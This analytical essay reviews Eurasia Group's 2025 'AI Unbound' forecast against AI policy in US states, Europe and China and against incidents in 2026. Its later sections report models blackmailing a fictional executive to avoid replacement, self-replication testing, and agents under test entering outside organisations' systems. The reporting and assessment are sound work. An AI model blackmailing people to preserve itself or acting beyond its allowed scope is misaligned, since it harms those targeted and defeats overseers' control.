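The entry was least accurate about the American states. In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the year's main budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. California enacted the AI law SB 53 that September, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

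| Law | Main duties for large frontier developers | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo independent audits every year | January 2027, audits from 2028 |

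Fines in California and New York reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audit requirement as the first in any state.

Bremmer and Kupchan said that California's bill might return, and they were right that nothing as strict as SB 1047 would pass. None of the three laws was in force during 2025, so technically the gap stayed open all year. But they underrated what the states could do with less ambitious laws. SB 53 restored part of what Washington gave up when it repealed Biden's order, and it required companies to publish their safety plans instead of only informing officials. The "confusing patchwork" they predicted has not really appeared for frontier models, since the three laws are similar and a company that meets the strictest deadline will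 usually meet the others. The phrase better describes state AI law as a whole, which also covers matters such as hiring and deepfakes.

The federal government did try to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025, Trump signed an order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with losing federal broadband money. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order's effect depends on judges and Congress. By June 2026, the department had joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported, and members of both parties had drafted a bill to override some state AI laws temporarily. Colorado's law has little to do with catastrophic risk, but a broad federal override could also block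 the state laws on frontier AI.

### Europe and the allies

The Paris summit of February 2025 went much as the entry had suggested. The American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". The United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration, which called for AI that is open, ethical, safe and trustworthy and endorsed international governance, according to The Cipher Brief's *At Paris AI Summit, Speed v Risk*. Dozens of other countries signed, including China. Britain, whose objections differed from America's, complained that the text was vague on governance and did not deal properly with national security. But within days it had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, as Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* noted. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published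 by RUSI, a British defence think tank, concluded that the meeting had revealed "deep fractures" in a process meant to build consensus.

The G7 kept working on AI but shifted its focus from safety to prosperity. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, found that the group's 2025 statement on AI and prosperity did not contain the word "safety". The United States had therefore stayed involved, though the forecast might have suggested it would leave, and the other members had moved towards its position. The EU-US Trade and Technology Council, which Eurasia Group expected Trump to dismantle, held its last ministerial meeting in April 2024. It seems to have lapsed without anyone formally abolishing it.

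The more hopeful forecast in "AI Unbound", that the AI safety institutes would probably keep working together, also held up. Their international network survived 2025, although it too dropped "safety" from its name that December. In 2026, both the American government and Britain's institute tested Fable's safeguards before its release, according to Anthropic. Working with the same company doesn't prove that the two governments cooperated closely with each other.

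By then, allies were more worried about whether they could use the best American models at all. On 1 June 2026, the European Commission announced an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos. Less than two weeks later, Washington barred all foreign nationals from it. At the G7 summit later that month, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, led side meetings on expanding access to advanced models, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported. Lutnick had also signed the letter to Anthropic.

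The EU's record is mixed. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began in August 2025, during the year for which Eurasia Group had forecast deregulation. That November, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The final amendment took effect in July 2026 and postponed those requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A week later, on 2 August, the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

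"Buyer's remorse" was therefore a fair description of Europe's mood, but the EU softened the parts of its law that matter least to the entry's argument. It kept its rules for frontier models and can now enforce them. Those models are more likely than recruitment tools to be involved in a breakout or a catastrophic accident.

### China

US relations with China deteriorated at first. In early February 2025, Trump raised tariffs on Chinese imports by 10%, and China retaliated (Post, 2025, *Eurasia Group Predicts Top Geopolitical Risks for 2025*). By April, each side had tariffs of more than 100% on the other. They agreed on a truce in May but then quarrelled over Chinese limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in many electronics and weapons. In October, Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea and they agreed on a one-year truce. The "unmanaged decoupling" that Eurasia Group forecast thus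 lasted some months before the two leaders began to manage it.

Washington's policy on chip exports was inconsistent. It scrapped Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited exports of AI chips worldwide, and promised a replacement, whose form was still unclear when the law firm Jenner & Block published *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. In April 2025, it blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, then allowed them again in July. In December, Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the more powerful H200. Allowing these sales loosened restrictions on a rival, which is not the kind of loosening Eurasia Group had in mind. It still fits the group's picture of a race without agreed limits, because more chips let Chinese developers train stronger models.

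The two governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They do not appear to have held another round in 2025, so Bremmer's prediction that Trump would probably stop the dialogue looks right for that year, though neither government formally cancelled it.

The break in US-China cooperation on AI did not last. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, both sides said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence' dialogue*, 2026) because the leaders had decided to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

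Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for their third summit of the year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, and that Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just beforehand. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is broader than the pledge on nuclear weapons that Biden obtained in 2024, but "involved" could mean anything from giving the order to monitoring a screen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump also opposed global rules on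 AI in Shenzhen, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control.

The two sides also agreed to maintain their trade truce, but this is not progress on AI safety. The truce commits each government to hold back tariffs and export bans, and either can see at once if the other breaks it. An agreement on AI safety would have to specify which systems developers may build or release, what tests these must pass, and how each country could check on laboratories in the other. Better trade relations make such talks easier to hold, and the incident channel could stop an accident from turning into a military crisis. But nothing the two governments had announced by early December 2026 would require a developer in either country to test, delay or change a model.

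## How was the warning received, and was it early?

The AI entry got little attention when it came out. CBS News named AI in its headline, alongside the leadership vacuum and Trump's presidency, but gave it only about 50 words. It gave twice as many to Elon Musk, who was not one of the ten risks. Bremmer told the network that AI was "fantastic technology" and that regulation was not keeping up with it.

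The trade magazine Risk Management put AI last, after China, Trump's economic policies, Russia and Iran. Its writer, Post, repeated the warning about a confusing patchwork of state laws. Post also mentioned something Bremmer and Kupchan had left out, the loss of Biden's policies curbing the government's own use of AI tools that discriminated by gender, race or disability. Neither article mentioned AI agents or a breakout, so readers learned that rules were falling behind, but not what Bremmer and Kupchan feared would result.

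Eurasia Group also emphasized other topics. Its press release for the launch quoted Bremmer comparing the leadership vacuum to the 1930s and the early Cold War, and included "AI unbound" in the list of titles. Coverage of the next report was similar. Axios' *Ian Bremmer* (2026) quoted the authors calling AI "the greatest opportunity and danger humanity has ever created", but gave only the title of that year's AI entry.

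AI policy researchers, sceptics of AI risk and critics of annual risk lists seem to have published almost nothing about "AI Unbound". They had little reason to respond, because the paper was about three pages long and specialists had been debating its main points for years. Their silence doesn't show that they agreed with it. The fullest public assessment came from Eurasia Group's own media arm.

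### GZERO Media's verdict

GZERO Media published *Top risks of 2025, reviewed* in late December 2025, and RealClearWorld's *Top Risks of 2025, Reviewed* (2025) linked to it on the 24th. The reviewer found AI the hardest of the ten risks to judge, because much of its development is hidden from the public, but concluded that the forecast "may have been a bit early". The reviewer's reasons were that China had forced the Trump administration to allow chip exports and that the Communist Party had shown it could manage any risk of AI disrupting its politics.

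Neither reason has much to do with guardrails. The chip exports show that China had bargaining power, mainly because it controls minerals that American industry needs. They gave Chinese developers more computing power without creating a safety test or a limit on what developers may build. The second reason concerns a threat to the Communist Party, which Bremmer and Kupchan never predicted. At most, Beijing's control shows that a determined government can regulate AI. That is a useful point against fatalism, but they forecast that most governments would choose not to.

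The remark about hidden development is fairer. Biden's reporting requirement had been repealed, and Fortune (2026) complained the following March that AI developers did not have to report incidents or let outsiders investigate them, although California had begun to require some reports in January. But only the technical half of the forecast was hard to see. The repeal, the Paris summit and the lapsed talks with China were all public, and the reviewer discussed none of them.

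The same reviewer called "US-China breakdown" the "least accurate prediction in the 2025 report", because the two governments had decided that direct conflict was a bad idea. GZERO Media's *Revisiting the top geopolitical risks of 2025* (2025), a short summary from 23 December, noted that relations had broken down "far more briefly than expected" but did not mention AI.

The reviewer did not connect the verdicts on China and AI, although the AI entry had based its "biggest danger" on the same prediction about China. Still, the trade truce did not revive the AI talks in 2025 or lead to a safety agreement. "AI Unbound" was therefore right about the outcome, but hostility between the two governments cannot have been the only obstacle.

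The review discloses that Eurasia Group owns GZERO Media. In an earlier GZERO Media review, *Reviewing the Top Risks of 2020*, the writer put the relationship more bluntly: "Ian Bremmer is my boss". The 2025 reviewer still admitted that the report had been wrong about the dollar, a ceasefire in Ukraine and the skill of Mexico's president. But "early" is a generous description of a forecast that hasn't come true, and without a deadline, nobody can show that the forecast was wrong rather than early.

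### "AI eats its users"

On 5 January 2026, less than two weeks after the review, Bremmer and Kupchan published Eurasia Group's *Top Risks 2026* (2026), which again ranked AI eighth, under the title "AI eats its users". They now expected some leading AI companies to adopt business models that would threaten social and political stability.

Bremmer and Kupchan expected AI companies under financial pressure to seek revenue from the hundreds of millions of people who used chatbots every day. Investment in AI was on course to exceed $3 trillion by 2030, and revenue would have to grow about tenfold to justify it. Businesses were slow to provide that revenue, since only about 10% of American firms used AI to produce goods and services. Cheap Chinese models were adding to the competition, and some developers were preparing to sell shares to the public. AI companies could put advertisements into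 conversations, exploit personal data, offer erotica or design chatbots to keep people talking. Bremmer and Kupchan argued that social media had followed a similar course, but that a chatbot that has learned someone's insecurities can exploit them far more precisely than a news feed can.

As evidence of dependence, they cited a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, in which 42% of high-school students said that they or their friends had used AI for companionship, and 19% said the same of romantic relationships. The true share of users was probably lower, because the question included friends and several students may have had the same friend in mind.

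The new entry refers to the old one only once. It describes a lack of regulation or agreed rules as "the scenario Eurasia Group warned about" in "AI unbound", and treats it as the condition in which companies already operate. This is hard to reconcile with the verdict that the forecast was early, if that verdict was about guardrails. The two are consistent only if GZERO Media's reviewer meant that the rules had weakened on schedule but the damage had not yet come.

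Bremmer and Kupchan also changed the kind of damage they feared. An AI breakout requires a very capable model and a failure of control, while a manipulative chatbot requires only a business decision that is legal in most places. They now wrote that the threat was "the decline of thinking, feeling, social humans", not superhuman machines. They did not explain why they had dropped the catastrophic accident from their warning. Perhaps they had become less impressed with the technology in the short term, since they stressed that even the best models still made things up and were unreliable in unpredictable ways.

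They also used the example of China better than the reviewer had. They wrote that Beijing was restricting chatbots designed to maximise engagement because Xi Jinping saw them as "spiritual opium". They argued from this that the harm was avoidable and that Washington was choosing to put private profits first.

Bremmer's comments in 2026 gave no sign that he thought the original warning was premature. In GZERO Media's *Will AI change the balance of power in the world?* (2026), recorded at Davos in January, he raised the prospect of an "AI Cuban missile crisis type moment" between the US and China. At the Munich Security Conference the next month, he told GZERO Media that there was "literally zero trust" between the two countries on AI. In late August, he returned to the lack of rules in a video commentary, *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (2026). In late September, he argued in *The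 world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026) that the two countries appeared to be heading for confrontation over AI, although they agreed that same month to set up a channel for AI incidents.

### Agents and misbehaviour in 2025

The forecast that AI agents would do more with less supervision came true within the year. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, estimated the longest software tasks that models could complete half the time. They measured a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it. In March 2025, the limit for the best model was about an hour. By the end of the year, METR's estimates for the best models had risen to several hours.

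People also misused agents, as Bremmer and Kupchan had expected. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers succeeded in a small number of cases, and the model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. Because people directed the attacks, they aren't evidence of whether a model would escape control. "AI unbound" had stressed the danger of rogue actors using open-weight models, but these attackers used a closed model, which is why Anthropic could notice them and cut off their accounts.

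Bremmer and Kupchan had also predicted "increasing signs of resistance to human control" in the most advanced models. Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) found such signs in *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers by giving them access to a fictional company's emails. In one test, a model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose him, two of them in 96% of runs. Fortune recalled that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had told a philosophy professor in 2023 that it could blackmail him, but Bing had no means of doing so, while the models in the 2025 experiment could send emails.

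The experiment is weaker evidence than the 96% figure makes it seem. The researchers had built a situation that left the model few other ways to protect itself, and they knew of no such case in real use. They also had no results from the year before, so they could not show that resistance was increasing.

One technical forecast was early. Bremmer and Kupchan wrote that new models would be able to "create self-replicas". In April 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself and keep running without permission. The institute found that models could already do many of the separate steps but did not yet pose a credible threat of completing the whole process.

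### Models that left their tests in 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems and reached internal data and credentials. Less than a week later, OpenAI said the agent was its own and had gone rogue during a test, according to the newsletter writer Elmira. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported three incidents in which its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. TechSpot reported that the incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 reviewed. A developer that runs this many tests will eventually see even behaviour this rare.

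eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta also disclosed that a model had reached real organisations' systems during a test. The Indian Express (2026) described a case involving Google's Gemini as the "first known breakout by Google's AI", wording close to Bremmer and Kupchan's.

In Anthropic's three cases, people made the first mistake. Anthropic had told the models, which were doing hacking exercises, that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The company called this a "failure of operational security". But it concluded in September that the models had also discounted evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they did. It wrote that the behaviour it most wanted, recognising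 a real target and stopping unprompted, had been the exception. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case that misconfiguration cannot explain. Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

Some analysts were unimpressed. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, one analyst joked that Anthropic was boasting of having beaten OpenAI by three incidents to one, and another doubted that the models had escaped on their own, since someone had prompted them to hack. The second analyst's doubt is reasonable if "escape" means that a model sets out to leave. It is less reassuring about agents in general, because people always give an agent its task, and what matters is whether the agent stays within the limits of that task. As for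 the suspicion of marketing, Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation, which would be risky for a publicity stunt.

How well these incidents match the forecast depends on what counts as a "breakout". If it means that a model leaves its test environment and enters other people's computers, the first publicly reported cases came about seven months after the forecast year ended, and "a bit early" is fair. If it means that a model keeps itself beyond its developers' control, none of these cases qualifies. The catastrophe that "AI Unbound" warned of did not happen in either year. The incidents caused no shortages of essential goods, no market collapse and no mass casualties, and it is impossible to tell yet whether that part of the warning was early or wrong.

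The incidents also give little support to the claim that weaker rules would cause such accidents. They happened while developers were testing their models for dangerous abilities, which Biden's order had encouraged. Requiring developers to report test results would not have kept a test off the internet. A rule on how to isolate tests might have, but neither the order's reporting duties nor SB 1047 focused on that.

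### Safety pauses and "hard limits"

Bremmer and Kupchan argued that AI developers would probably face meaningful constraints only when they ran short of data, computing power, energy or money, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down for a different reason.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards | Two weeks |
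| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| Anthropic, announced in November | The main training run for its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the company's own "critical" threshold for hacking ability. The September pause followed another lapse, in which a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

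OpenAI's two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, but some of their effects lasted longer. After the first pause, a significant number of jobs stayed on hold until the company had moved them to safer environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The new procedures also require staff to pause a run if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of an alert, Fortune (2026) reported in August. eWeek put the extra computing needed for safety monitoring at 20%. If that applied to all of OpenAI's development, the same chips would do about a sixth less work, and over a year OpenAI would lose more work than it did from both pauses combined.

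Anthropic's delay is a clearer exception to the "hard limits" claim. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended), and that no incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI, by contrast, had acted only after something went wrong, much as Bremmer had predicted to Big Think.

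It is doubtful, though, that the six-week delay was meaningful. The AI Futures Project (2026), a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and its competitors could keep training.

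A pause may help even if it barely delays the next model, since a company that spends six weeks securing its systems could handle that model better. But Bremmer and Kupchan were writing about constraints on AI's growth, and these pauses constrained it only slightly. Unlike a shortage of electricity, the pauses were also voluntary, so a company can end one as soon as a competitor pulls ahead.
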